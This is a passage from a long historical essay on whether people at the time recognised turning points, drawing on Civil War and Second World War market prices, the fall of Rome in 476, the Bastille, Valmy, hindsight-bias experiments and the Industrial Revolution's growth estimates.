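| **23 September 1862** | −0.44% | Battle of Antietam and the Emancipation Proclamation |
| **8 January 1863** | −1.40% | Plan to issue $300 million more in greenbacks |
| **6 July 1863** | +1.56% | Union victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg |
| **27 August 1863** | −0.63% | None found |
| **12 July 1864** | +4.80% | Confederate retreat from Washington |
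| **24 August 1864** | +0.40% | Rumours of a peace conference |
| **8 March 1865** | +2.60% | None found |

The shifts look small because they show only the first day's effect. Each day's price depended heavily on the prices before it, so the effect built up. With no other news, the shift of 6 July 1863 would eventually have raised the price by about 31 per cent.

Traders and historians agree that both Gettysburg and the Emancipation Proclamation mattered, although the price fell after the Proclamation. Willard and colleagues think traders realised that the Union would now have to destroy the South's social order to win, which meant a longer and more expensive war. The New York Herald wrongly expected the South to give up rather than risk emancipation.

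The largest shift came after a Confederate army under Jubal Early got within five miles of the White House in July 1864 and then retreated, which most historians treat as a minor event. The price of greenbacks in gold rose sharply, probably because traders no longer feared that the Confederates could bring the war back to the North. But the size of a shift is a poor measure of an event's importance. Gettysburg made a Union victory more likely but also suggested that winning would be expensive, and these had opposite effects on the price. Greenbacks were also worth much less by 1864, so the same rise in their gold price was a larger percentage.

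Several famous events had no lasting effect on the price. The Second Battle of Bull Run and Lincoln's removal of General George McClellan did not move it noticeably even for a day. When voters re-elected Lincoln in November 1864, the price dipped, then recovered two days later. The price alone does not show whether traders thought these events unimportant or had expected them, in which case the price already allowed for them.

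Two of the seven shifts also had no obvious cause. Willard and colleagues chose not to search old newspapers for one, since a determined researcher can find some news to explain almost any price movement. On 4 July 1864, eight days before traders made their largest reassessment of the war, the New York Times complained that they were "as blind as bats to what may happen next month".

Like the measure of resonance in the French debates, this method depends on hindsight. The economists counted a shift as a turning point only if it lasted 50 trading days, so nobody could have identified one by this rule on the day it happened. A trader on 6 July 1863 knew that the price had jumped and presumably thought the higher price was justified, but could not know whether later news would reverse it.

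The turning points also depend on which side of the war a trader was on. Weidenmier (*Turning Points in the U.S. Civil War*, 2002) collected prices of Confederate money from newspapers in Richmond and other southern cities and found different turning points. War news did not always move Union and Confederate money in opposite directions. Contemporaries in New York and Richmond could therefore judge the same war differently, even when both had money at stake.

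Frey and Kucher (2000), in *History as Reflected in Capital Markets*, used a similar method for the Second World War. They studied the monthly prices of German, Austrian, French, Belgian and Swiss government bonds on the Swiss exchange, which stayed open for most of the war and did not control prices. The bonds were denominated in Swiss francs, so a government could not reduce its debt by printing its own money. They first looked for shifts in the prices of all the bonds together, then for shifts in each country's bond prices relative to the rest.

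The invasion of Poland in September 1939 caused the largest fall in the overall index, 26 per cent. German bonds fell by 39 per cent relative to the others. They had already fallen by 17 per cent in March, when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, so by then investors saw a serious danger of war but did not think it certain. French bonds never fell below 20 per cent of their face value, even after France stopped paying interest in November 1942. Some investors evidently expected France to become independent again and resume payments, which it did.

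Germany's surrender in May 1945 did not produce a break in the price of German bonds. They had fallen by 34 per cent in February, when the Allied leaders met at Yalta and agreed to demand complete surrender and divide Germany into occupation zones. By May, investors can have learned little from the surrender that they did not already expect. Yet the surrender was one of the most important events of the century. The best time to look for evidence that people recognised a turning point may therefore be when they first became convinced it was coming, before the event itself.

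Frey and Kucher found that German bonds fell only 5 per cent around the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which was followed within days by war between Germany and the United States. The bonds had been falling since the summer, so investors may already have doubted that Germany would win, which could explain why they reacted so little to an event that did so much to decide the war. They were also judging only whether Germany would repay its debts, a narrower question than how the war would change the world.

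Some of the explanations are less convincing. German bonds rose by 8 per cent in the summer of 1936, and Frey and Kucher suggest that the Berlin Olympics made the Nazi government look peaceable. If so, investors were badly misled. But many things happened that summer, and we cannot tell from monthly prices which of them raised the bonds' value. The overall index also fell by 5 per cent in July 1947, during the conferences on the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. Frey and Kucher infer that investors saw the Cold War beginning, but hindsight makes that explanation easier to reach.

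Willard and colleagues suggested using prices in the same way to study the months before August 1914. The historian Niall Ferguson examined the prices of the great powers' bonds in London before the First World War and found little sign that investors expected it. Prices barely moved when a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, and fell sharply only in the last week of July, after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia.

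Investors did not foresee the war, but that does not prove their estimates were unreasonable. Crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, over Bosnia in 1908 and in the Balkans in 1912 had all raised fears of a general European war, and each had ended without one. Anyone who sold each time would have acted on four false alarms before the real one. Because most events that look like the start of something enormous are not, investors in July 1914 faced much the same difficulty as the diplomats did with their cables.

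## Recognition at the time and recognition invented later: Rome, the Bastille and Valmy

Unlike market prices, people's accounts of what they thought can change once they know the outcome, so it matters when they wrote them. A chronicler may describe a turning point that nobody noticed at the time, and a memoirist may claim to have noticed one immediately.

### The quiet end of the western empire

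In August 476 Odoacer, a barbarian officer in Roman service, led soldiers in Italy in a rebellion because their commander, Orestes, had refused them land. They killed Orestes and deposed his young son, Romulus Augustulus, the emperor in the West. Odoacer sent the boy to live on a family estate in Campania with a generous allowance. Textbooks usually date the end of the western Roman Empire to this deposition, but Croke (1983), in *A.D. 476*, finds that no contemporary in the West commented on its significance.

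People at the time had good reason not to see the deposition of Romulus in 476 as a turning point. Nine men had held the western throne since March 455, and it had stood vacant five times between them, once for almost a year and a half, so deposing an emperor was not unusual. There was also another emperor, Julius Nepos. Orestes had driven him out in 475, but he lived in Dalmatia until 480, and Odoacer minted coins in his name. The Roman senate did tell Zeno, the emperor in Constantinople, that one ruler was now enough for both halves of the empire, but this looks like an announcement of the end only to someone who knows that no western emperor followed. In Danto's terms, "Romulus was the last emperor" is a narrative sentence. In the early sixth century, some people still hoped for a restoration.

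The earliest surviving statement that the western empire ended in 476 comes from Marcellinus, an official from the Balkans who wrote a Latin chronicle in Constantinople in about 518 or 519. He wrote that the western empire, which Augustus had been the first to rule, perished with Augustulus. The University of Cincinnati's *UC historian explores Roman identity after fall of Rome* (2019) quotes the historian Marion Kruse, who dates the statement to 514. Both dates are about forty years after the event. A lost history by Eustathius of Epiphaneia may have called Romulus Augustulus the last emperor a few years before Marcellinus did. A later writer who probably used that history counted 1,303 years from Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, to Romulus, its last emperor. The shared name probably helped people remember the date.

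Even writers looking back disagreed about when the western empire fell, and Marcellinus himself gave more than one date. Under the year 454 he wrote that it fell with Aetius, the general who had held off Attila the Hun. The ninth-century chronicler Theophanes, drawing on older sources, thought the West had no effective emperor after 465.

The Italian historian Arnaldo Momigliano called 476 the noiseless fall of an empire. He accepted a theory that Symmachus, a Roman senator living under Gothic kings, was the first to see the year as the end, and that Marcellinus copied the idea from Symmachus's lost history. Croke agrees that the turning point was a later creation but rejects this explanation. Marcellinus leaves out the emperor Avitus and treats two others as usurpers, as the court in Constantinople did, and a Roman senator would hardly have described his own emperors that way. A senator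 would also have been more likely to choose 480, when the last emperor the senate recognised died. According to the theory, Symmachus was writing in 519, at about the same time as Marcellinus, who supposedly copied him. Croke concludes that the date came from Constantinople's own records.

Kruse (2015) argues in *The Politics of Roman Memory in the Age of Justinian* that losing Rome caused a crisis of identity in the eastern empire, and that people in and around its government responded by rewriting Roman history. The emperor Justinian later sent armies to reconquer Italy. Lambrecht (2022) points out in a review of Kruse's book that a Roman war against the Roman heartland was hard to justify. It would have been easier to justify if everyone agreed that the empire there had already ended. But Marcellinus first wrote before Justinian came to power, so the need to justify the war can explain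 why the idea was useful, not where it came from.

Another reviewer, Bespalchikova, thinks Kruse successfully challenges the belief that contemporaries were indifferent to 476 and that modern historians invented the fall. Kruse has a good case that modern historians didn't invent it, since Marcellinus wrote more than twelve centuries before Edward Gibbon. The claim that contemporaries were indifferent is harder to overturn, because the writers Kruse discusses worked under emperors who reigned from 491 onwards. They mostly belonged to the next generation, and had seen at least fifteen years pass without a new emperor in Italy.

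When the Visigoths sacked Rome in 410, Saint Jerome wrote that "the whole world was destroyed with the destruction of a single city", in the translation given in L'Unione Sarda's *When a civilization destroys itself*. The western empire lasted another 66 years. Little changed in Italy in the autumn of 476, and the senate gained influence under Odoacer and his successor, Theoderic. If the western empire declined over decades, then Jerome's reaction was not simply a false alarm, the people of 476 overlooked no great break that year, and Marcellinus gave a convenient date to a gradual change.

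### Nine days in July 1789

The French Revolution is a better example of a turning point being recognised at the time. Sewell's 1996 essay *Historical events as transformations of structures* follows the National Assembly day by day as its members changed their minds about the storming of the Bastille.

On 17 June 1789 the commoners' deputies at Versailles declared themselves the National Assembly, claiming to speak for the nation. King Louis XVI brought troops towards Paris, and on 11 July he dismissed Jacques Necker, his popular finance minister. On 14 July a crowd searching for gunpowder attacked the Bastille, a royal fortress that held only seven prisoners. Nearly a hundred of the attackers died. The crowd killed the governor and carried his head through the streets on a pike.

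At first the deputies were horrified. The historian Lynn Hunt quotes a newspaper's report that their session on 15 July opened with "whimpers, tears, groans, lamentations and sobs". Then the king came to the Assembly and promised to withdraw his troops, and deputies who travelled to Paris that afternoon met cheering crowds. The king recalled Necker on 16 July and went to Paris the next day, where he accepted a cockade in the revolutionaries' colours. By that night, the attack that had looked like a catastrophe two days earlier appeared to have saved the Assembly.

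More violence forced the deputies to decide what they approved of. On 20 July the Marquis de Lally-Tollendal proposed a proclamation against disorder, and Robespierre objected that it might condemn the uprising that had won them their liberty. Two days later a Paris crowd murdered two royal officials. On 23 July the Assembly adopted a proclamation against disorder, but by then its members were treating the taking of the Bastille as a legitimate act by the nation. In Sewell's account, these debates produced the modern idea of a revolution. The word had previously covered almost any great change in a state's affairs, but now it meant an uprising in which the people use their own authority to replace a regime.

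*Sewell on history* (2009) quotes Sewell's definition of events as a "relatively rare subclass of happenings that significantly transforms structures". By that definition, the fighting alone did not make the fall of the Bastille an event. In April troops had shot rioters in the same part of Paris, and nobody called that a revolution. July was different, according to *Storming the Bastille, and what makes an event revolutionary* (2015), because the king and the Assembly were still fighting over who held supreme authority. The deputies had said that the people's will was sovereign, so they could interpret a crowd's violence as that will in action, which strengthened their own claim to power.

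It also changed what later crowds thought they could do. The National Endowment for the Humanities describes how mass demonstrations and attacks on government buildings became so common that people just called them *journées*, or "days". On 5 October a crowd of mostly women marched on Versailles. If the deputies had agreed in July that the attack on the Bastille was an ordinary crime, later crowds would have had a much weaker precedent.

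A deputy who called 14 July a revolution helped to make it one, which complicates the idea of recognition. His judgement could still be correct and well founded, since by 23 July he could point to the king's retreat. But it would be a mistake to score it like a foreign ambassador's forecast, because the deputy could vote on what the Assembly did next, while the ambassador had to guess.

However, calling something a revolution was not enough to make it one. *Sovereignty at Stake in 1789* (Blackman, 2020) distinguishes between declaring a nation sovereign, as the deputies did on 17 June, and having a body that can make and carry out policies. The deputies' interpretation lasted partly because the king doubted that his soldiers would retake Paris. If he had sent them in and won, prosecutors might have used the July speeches as evidence in treason trials. Sewell explains convincingly how the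 deputies changed their minds, but it is harder to tell how much their interpretation added to the effect of the king losing control of his capital.

Ordinary citizens also thought something momentous had happened. *‘Un depot précieux’*, a study of objects from the siege, describes models of the Bastille carved from its stones, and medals and buttons made from the irons that had held its prisoners. People kept them because they believed the Bastille's fall mattered to all of humanity. Some of this was good salesmanship by the contractor who demolished the building, but it depended on people wanting to buy the objects.

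### What Goethe said at Valmy

The best-known claim to have recognised a turning point as it happened concerns a battle three years later in the Revolution. In September 1792 a Prussian army was marching on Paris to restore the king's authority. On the 20th, French guns stopped it near the village of Valmy, in an exchange of cannon fire that killed or wounded only about 500 men. Neither side clearly won. The Prussians stayed nearby for another ten days before retreating.

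Johann Wolfgang von Goethe was travelling with the Prussians as a companion of the Duke of Weimar. In *Campaign in France* he writes that someone in a dispirited group of men asked him that evening what he made of the day. He says he told them that a new epoch in world history had begun, and that they could say they had been there.

Goethe published this remark in 1822. By then he knew that France had become a republic, and that its armies had conquered much of Europe under Napoleon and lost it again. No known document from 1792 records it. A Prussian officer, Christian von Massenbach, had already put the idea in print in his 1809 memoirs, where he called the date the most important day of the century.

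A letter Goethe wrote to his friend Karl Ludwig von Knebel on 27 September 1792 gives his story some support. He wrote that he was glad to have seen everything with his own eyes, and that when people spoke of this important epoch he would be able to say he had played a very small part in it. This is close to what he said he told the men, that they could say they had been there. But the "important epoch" could be the whole campaign or the Revolution, and he didn't tell Knebel that a new age had started on the day of the cannonade.

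A perceptive observer could have reached a more modest conclusion that evening. Many people had expected professional soldiers to scatter the French, and their failure to do so made it less likely that the Prussians would crush the Revolution that autumn. Goethe may well have seen this, but the evidence that he saw much further comes from a book he wrote later, when the battle's significance was clear to everyone.

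### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

Goethe may have misremembered rather than lied. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) found that people misremember their own predictions once they think they know what happened. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong. Later they asked the students to recall their answers. After three to six months, more than four in five remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

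Fischhoff also ran experiments that year to measure hindsight bias in people who had made no earlier prediction. In one of them, students read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. All the students then used the facts in the account to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

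| Outcome | Average estimate without an outcome | Average estimate by those told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| **British victory** | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| **Gurkha victory** | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| **Stalemate, no peace settlement** | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| **Stalemate, with a peace settlement** | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Learning an outcome raised students' estimates of its probability by about 18 percentage points on average. False outcomes had much the same effect as the true one, a British victory. Students also gave more weight to facts in the account that fitted the outcome they had read.

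Fischhoff then told other students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still too high. In a third experiment, students who knew an outcome guessed what people who did not know it had said, and they overestimated again. Historians face the same task when they ask what was obvious in 1789 or 476.

These were small experiments with students who had little at stake, and the effect is often weaker elsewhere. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham reviewed 122 studies in 1991 and found a small average effect. An effect of that size is a reason to check memoirs against letters and diaries, much as Taleb valued Shirer's diary over later histories, but not to dismiss every memoir.

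Hindsight bias can make people seem better or worse at recognising turning points than they were. It can lead us to give Goethe too much credit, because he may have remembered a vague sense of importance as a definite prophecy. It can also make the Romans of 476 seem to have missed the obvious, because the significance of the senate's message to Zeno is plain to anyone who knows that there were no more western emperors.

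### Announcing a turning point

The opposite mistake is to declare one's own time a turning point, as politicians often do. The historian David Motadel, in The Guardian's *Are we at a turning point in world history?* (2025), notes that Joe Biden told the United Nations that the world was at "another inflection point" and used the phrase in many speeches. Biden said that the early 1970s, when he first entered the Senate, had also been an inflection point. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has adopted the phrase too.

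"Inflection point" is an odd term for a turning point in history. In mathematics, it means the point where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other. The curve of factory electrification reached that point in about 1919, and nobody could have noticed it at the time.

Motadel thinks leaders use such language to rally support and to give themselves and their time historical importance. He shows that the habit is old. In 1789 the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier celebrated that "in two minutes the work of centuries was overturned". People announced new eras in 1848, during both world wars, when the Berlin Wall fell and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Motadel sides with Braudel and warns that fixating on dramatic moments distracts from the slow changes beneath them.

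His examples do not prove that such announcements are usually wrong. Most historians still think 1789, the world wars and 1989 were very important. The clearest disappointment on the list is 1848, when revolutionaries across Europe hailed a new age and governments defeated most of them within about a year. Edmund Burke loathed the French Revolution, but in 1790, before the Terror, the execution of the king or the long European war, he called it "the most astonishing" thing that had "hitherto happened in the world". He had no wish to flatter the revolutionaries, though he did have a motive to exaggerate, because he wanted to alarm his readers.

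A list of famous announcements leaves out most of the false alarms, because people forget those speeches along with the summits and treaties they celebrated. Risi and Sharma roughly estimated the full number with a simple web search, which found the phrase "historic moment" more than 100 times a month. Many of those uses must refer to the same events, but there can't be nearly that many turning points. A politician's announcement of one is therefore very weak evidence, since the politician would probably have said the same in an ordinary year.

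### Why recent milestones look crowded

Lists of great events seem to offer better evidence that the present is special. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* gathers 128 milestones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to the emergence of AI in 2023, and they crowd together towards the present. Its author, Theodore Modis, groups them into 14 main milestones and uses the gaps to estimate how much complexity each added to human life:

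added complexity = importance ÷ years until the next milestone

He treats the 14 milestones as equally important, so the gaps between them determine the result. A milestone with a 50-year gap after it adds twenty times as much complexity as one with a 1,000-year gap. By this method, complexity has risen steeply and is now at about its peak.

Forgetting alone could produce a rise like this. Suppose that every century has 16 milestones, and that people forget half of the ones they still remember every hundred years. A list drawn up today would contain 16 from the past century, 8 from the century before, then 4, 2 and 1. More than half the list would come from the past hundred years, and the pace of history would appear to double every century although it had never changed. In general, if *r* is the true number of milestones per century and *h* is the time in which people forget half of them,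 then

milestones listed from *t* years ago = *r* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If history really did speed up, doubling its pace every *h* years, and nobody forgot anything, the list would have the same shape. The list alone therefore cannot show whether history accelerated or people forgot earlier events.

Older lists can help, because forgetting should make milestones cluster near the date each list was written. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams thought history was accelerating towards his own time. He gave the mechanical age 300 years, the electrical age about 17 and the next about four, and by one of his calculations, human thought would reach its limit in 1921.

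Some of the crowding is probably real, since the faster growth of world output after 1820 does not depend on which inventions people remember. Modis tries to reduce the influence of personal taste by combining several lists and singling out 56 milestones that appear more than once. This helps if one compiler has a peculiar interest in, say, chemistry, but it does not correct for forgetting, because all the compilers worked within the past few decades. ChatGPT supplied one of the lists, and its information about history comes largely from recent writing.

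## What contemporaries saw of the Industrial Revolution

Some historians suspect that the Industrial Revolution was made into a turning point only later, as the fall of the western Roman Empire in 476 seems to have been. The name refers to Britain's change from farming and handicrafts to machines, factories and coal, which textbooks usually place between about 1760 and 1850. The name became standard in English only after 1884, when the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject were published. In 1982 the economic historian Rondo Cameron called it a misnomer because he thought the change was too slow to count as a revolution.

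The smooth theory predicts that people notice change over decades rather than years, and that specialists in the first industries affected notice it first. The Industrial Revolution was the largest economic change on record, so if it was also slow, it is the main test of these predictions.

### Witnesses from 1789 to 1884

*The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) collects statements by people who thought something extraordinary was happening to British industry. The table counts years from 1769, when Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine and James Watt patented his improved steam engine.

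| Year | Witness | Years since 1769 | What he had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1789** | William Combe, journalist | 20 | Arkwright's spinning machine |
| **1812** | Robert Southey, poet | 43 | Machinery and its effect on the poor |
| **1814** | Patrick Colquhoun, magistrate and statistician | 45 | Cotton, wool and steam engines |
| **1822** | Lord Liverpool, prime minister | 53 | The growth of national wealth |
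| **1824** | William Huskisson, trade minister | 55 | Cotton exports |
| **1845** | Friedrich Engels, socialist | 76 | Steam, spinning machines and the factory working class |
| **1884** | Arnold Toynbee, historian | 115 | All of these, as a single event |

Combe wrote that Arkwright's machine, which spun more than 4,000 threads at once from one water wheel, had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". He had evidence, since cotton mills were multiplying and trade figures showed a steep rise in raw cotton imports. He added the remark to a new edition of Adam Anderson's history of commerce. Anderson had written in 1764 that Britain's economic advances had "not been sudden, but gradual", so the new edition contained both a smooth theory and a bumpy one.

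Southey thought the lives of the poor had barely changed between the Reformation and about 1770. Since then, he wrote in 1812, "a tremendous change has been going on", mostly for the worse, and he blamed machinery and the factories it had made possible. Colquhoun, who had studied the cotton industry in the 1780s, was delighted by the same change. He said the progress of manufactures over the past thirty years, and especially during the wars with France, "exceeds all credibility".

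The wars gave people a good reason to doubt that the change would last. Britain fought France for most of the years between 1793 and 1815, and many people feared that its manufacturers owed their success to wartime conditions. When trade slumped after the peace, they seemed to be right. People could look back over fifty years and conclude that British industry did not depend on war only after business recovered in the early 1820s. Lord Liverpool then told Parliament that a man returning after leaving the country before 1792 would find its "whole face" altered. In a February 1822 speech recorded in Hansard, the published record of parliamentary debates, he used the three censuses taken since 1801 to argue that the population had grown more in twenty or thirty years than in the whole century before.

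Huskisson offered the strongest figures. Hansard reports him telling the Commons in March 1824 that cotton exports had risen from £864,000 in 1785 to more than £33 million in 1822, and that nothing in the history of commerce could "at all compare with this". These official values used fixed prices, so they measured the quantity of goods rather than what buyers paid. They imply average growth of about 10 per cent a year. Over the same period, exports of woollen cloth, the country's traditional staple, rose only from nearly £5 million to about £6 million.

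Huskisson had a motive for emphasising cotton, since he wanted to lower the duties on silk and argued that cotton had flourished because Parliament had left it alone. But cotton exports had grown, whatever the cause. He also imagined that if someone had proposed freeing the cotton trade forty years earlier, an MP would have asked how England, with so little machinery, could compete with cheap Indian labour. Huskisson was mocking his opponents, but that would have been a sensible question in 1784.

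French-speaking observers had coined the phrase "industrial revolution" by 1799, and writers had been using it for decades when Engels described one in 1845. In his chapter *The classical economists* (2016), the historian E. A. Wrigley treats the name's late spread in English as indirect evidence that contemporaries did not see what was happening. This is weak evidence, because people can recognise a change without agreeing on a name for it. Combe and Southey, for example, had both already called this change a revolution of some kind.

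The people Hardy quotes are a biased sample of contemporaries. He was tracing the origins of an idea, so he quoted people who held it, and not any journalists who announced revolutions in industries that then stagnated.

Witnesses who were impressed by the cotton industry were right that something new had happened, but they also greatly underestimated how much had changed in the centuries before it. Southey's claim that little had changed since the Reformation was wrong. Hardy's *The making of Industrial Britain* (2016) cites an estimate that 37.7 per cent of English workers were already in manufacturing, building and similar work in about 1710. Two earlier writers, the merchant Joshua Gee in 1729 and Adam Smith in 1776, had traced the rise of English manufactures to the reign of Elizabeth I, who died in 1603.

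### Who seems to have missed it

Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, conclude that very few Britons realised they were living through a change that mattered to the whole world. They say most of the population and most of the governing class seemed unaware of it, as did Jane Austen, Keats, Shelley, Byron, Wordsworth, Edmund Burke and the leading economists. They name Colquhoun and the factory owner Robert Owen as exceptions.

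Much of this ignorance is easy to understand. Industry was concentrated in a few regions, while the landowners who governed Britain lived mostly in the countryside and spent the season in London or Bath. Large parts of southern England, Wales, Scotland and Ireland looked much as they always had. National statistics were also poor. Before the first census in 1801, a sizeable minority of educated people believed the population was static or shrinking. England had only 15 towns with more than 20,000 people that year, but by 1851 it had 63, and the change was hard to miss.

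The list of famous people who supposedly missed the Industrial Revolution is unfair. Smith died in 1790, Burke in 1797 and Austen in 1817, before most of the change had happened. Byron devoted his first speech in the House of Lords, in 1812, to defending Nottingham textile workers who had smashed machines. Wordsworth wrote in *The Excursion* (1814) that he had lived to see "a new and unforeseen creation rise", and described factories that ran through the night. Both men noticed industry. Expecting it to transform the world is a much harder test, and Combe might have failed it too.

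Foreign visitors could compare Britain with home. Riello and O'Brien draw on about 70 of their accounts, mostly written between 1815 and 1851. One visitor saw so many factory chimneys rising like obelisks that he thought he might have arrived in Egypt. Alexis de Tocqueville described thirty or forty factories towering on the hills around Manchester. But the French economist Michel Chevalier complained that travellers marvelled at the ships, chimneys and gaslights without asking where the wealth came from.

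Most of these visitors misjudged how long the change would last. Many thought that England had built its prosperity on false foundations, and one compared commercial industry to the moon, saying that it waxed and waned and left people in misery. Engels, who knew Manchester much better than they did, wrongly expected a workers' revolution in England.

### Why the leading economists expected growth to stop

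Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo thought harder about economic growth than anyone else of their time, and all three believed that it could not continue for long. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, argues that they were being reasonable. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Almost everything people use comes from the land. It supplies food, wool, leather and timber, and even metals require wood or charcoal for smelting.
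2. The amount of land is fixed.
3. As the population grows, farmers have to cultivate poorer land or work the old land harder.
4. Each additional worker therefore produces less than the one before, which economists call *diminishing returns*.
5. Eventually wages and profits fall so low that growth stops.

Suppose ten workers farm the best land in a valley and each grows enough food for six people. Ten more farm poorer land and each feeds four, and another ten farm a stony hillside and each feeds two. The average number of people fed per worker falls from six to five, then to four, though nobody has become lazier or less skilful. Better farming methods could raise all these figures, but the economists expected population to catch up.

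They also had the real example of the Dutch, who had been the richest people in Europe. About a quarter of the Dutch lived in towns of 5,000 or more by 1600, a level that England barely exceeded two centuries later. Yet Dutch growth had faltered in the late seventeenth century. Smith noticed that the Dutch government could borrow at 2 per cent when the British government paid 3, and concluded that the Dutch were running out of profitable ways to invest. He thought Holland was close to having its "full complement of riches", and that England was heading towards the same limit but was further from it.

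Every earlier burst of growth had eventually faded, so history seemed to support the economists. Macfarlane, in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World*, quotes Wrigley's remark that what looks to us like gathering momentum seemed to some of the ablest contemporaries "a prelude to stasis". The economists were relying on a base rate, which is usually good practice, but they were wrong because Britain had begun to do something that no earlier economy had done on the same scale.

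Britain was burning coal, which contains energy that plants captured over millions of years. Plants capture less than half a per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, which limited how much fuel, fodder and food a country could grow in a year. A ton of coal gives about as much heat as the wood that a hectare of woodland grows in a year, and in the early nineteenth century British miners were digging up more than 20 million tons a year. To replace that with firewood, Britain would have needed a forest nearly as large as the island. At first coal supplied only heat, for homes, salt pans, brick kilns and eventually iron furnaces. The steam engine then turned the heat into motion, so coal could also do work that had required horses, which needed land for their fodder.

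This makes the economists' mistake look understandable, although coal was already widely used. Wrigley's figures, which VoxEU reproduces, show that coal supplied about 11 per cent of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s, 50 per cent in the first decade of the eighteenth century and 79 per cent in the first decade of the nineteenth. The totals include the food that people and draught animals ate. Ricardo's country was already getting most of its energy from coal when he wrote in 1817 that the laws of nature had limited what the land could produce.

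Coal may have been easy to overlook because its use grew so steadily. Consumption per head doubled about every fifty years for three centuries, with no sudden jump to make anyone reconsider. The economists also lacked a concept they needed, as Darwin and Sedgwick did at Cwm Idwal. Physicists developed the modern concept of energy only in the middle of the nineteenth century, and without it a coal fire, a horse and a field of oats do not look like versions of the same thing.

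Food was a different matter, because coal could not replace it. British farmers still grew about 90 per cent of the country's food in 1800, and the population was soon growing fast enough to double in about forty years. By all past experience, living standards should have collapsed. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill still thought that diminishing returns must eventually restrain manufacturing as well as farming.

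### How fast the economy really grew

Economists have greatly reduced their estimates of how fast Britain grew during the Industrial Revolution. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first comprehensive figures. They estimated that output per head grew more than three times as fast after 1785 as it had on average earlier in the century.

In 1982 C. Knick Harley argued that such estimates had given too much weight to the most spectacular industries. Cotton output rose about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, while most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 per cent. One widely used index was built on the assumption that industries without records grew as fast as the average of those with them, which in effect doubled cotton's weight from 6 to 12 per cent. If every other industry had doubled its output, total industrial output would have risen 3.3-fold with cotton weighted at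 6 per cent, but 4.5-fold with cotton at 12 per cent.

Nicholas Crafts published revised figures for the whole economy in 1985, which put the rise in output per head between 1760 and 1831 at 29 per cent, or less than 0.4 per cent a year. Deane and Cole's earlier estimates had implied a rise of 87 per cent, or 0.9 per cent a year. Historians agreed about how rich Britain was by the middle of the nineteenth century, so slower growth meant that the country must have been much richer in 1760 than they had thought. Wrigley concludes that output per head probably grew at least as fast in the century before 1750 as in the century after.

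Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992) that national averages hide what was revolutionary. They pointed to the employment of women and children, the specialisation of whole regions and the new methods used in trades such as pottery, glass and metalworking, for which the growth figures relied on guesswork. They also noted that Crafts himself had examined industrial output in seven European countries and found a prolonged rise in the growth rate only in Britain and Hungary. Germany and Russia plainly industrialised too, so either the figures were wrong or a country can have an industrial revolution without such a rise.

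Crafts and Harley responded with slightly lower estimates of industrial growth. They agreed that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was historically unique, but denied that it had accelerated sharply within a single generation. Historians still largely accept their figures, but they also accept Berg and Hudson's objection, because the two sides were measuring different things and the national economy could grow slowly while Lancashire changed drastically.

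Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, approached the question through wages and population, which have much better records than output. In its simplest form, their method uses this equation:

ln *W* = constant + ln *A* − *α* × ln *L*

Here *W* is the real wage, *L* is the number of workers, *A* is productivity, and *α* measures how much additional workers reduce wages when land is fixed. If *α* is one half, doubling the population should cut wages by about 29 per cent. If wages instead stay the same, productivity must have risen by about 41 per cent.

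Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost back at their 1300 levels, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. But during the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and by about 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

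Even that modest acceleration depends on how the estimates treat coal and steam. Bouscasse and colleagues let *α* fall by about half between 1760 and 1860, because production came to rely less on land. If they hold it constant, the break is far sharper, with productivity growing by 16 per cent a decade in the nineteenth century, because the shift away from land then appears as productivity growth rather than as a change in the structure of the economy.

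People could not easily have felt the change in either version. At 2 per cent a decade, productivity rises by only about 10 per cent in fifty years. Rapid population growth also held down wages in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, so a labourer who compared his pay with his father's might have seen no progress.

### The steam engine's late effect

Many admirers of the new industry gave the steam engine much of the credit. Colquhoun praised it in 1814, and in 1824 Liverpool and Huskisson backed a campaign to put a statue of Watt in Westminster Abbey, an unprecedented honour for an inventor. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates how much steam actually contributed by adding the effect of workers having more steam power to the effect of engines and railways becoming cheaper to run.

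| Period | Steam's yearly contribution to growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| **1760–1800** | 0.01 percentage points |
| **1800–1830** | 0.02 |
| **1830–1850** | 0.20 |
| **1850–1870** | 0.38 |
| **1870–1910** | 0.21 |

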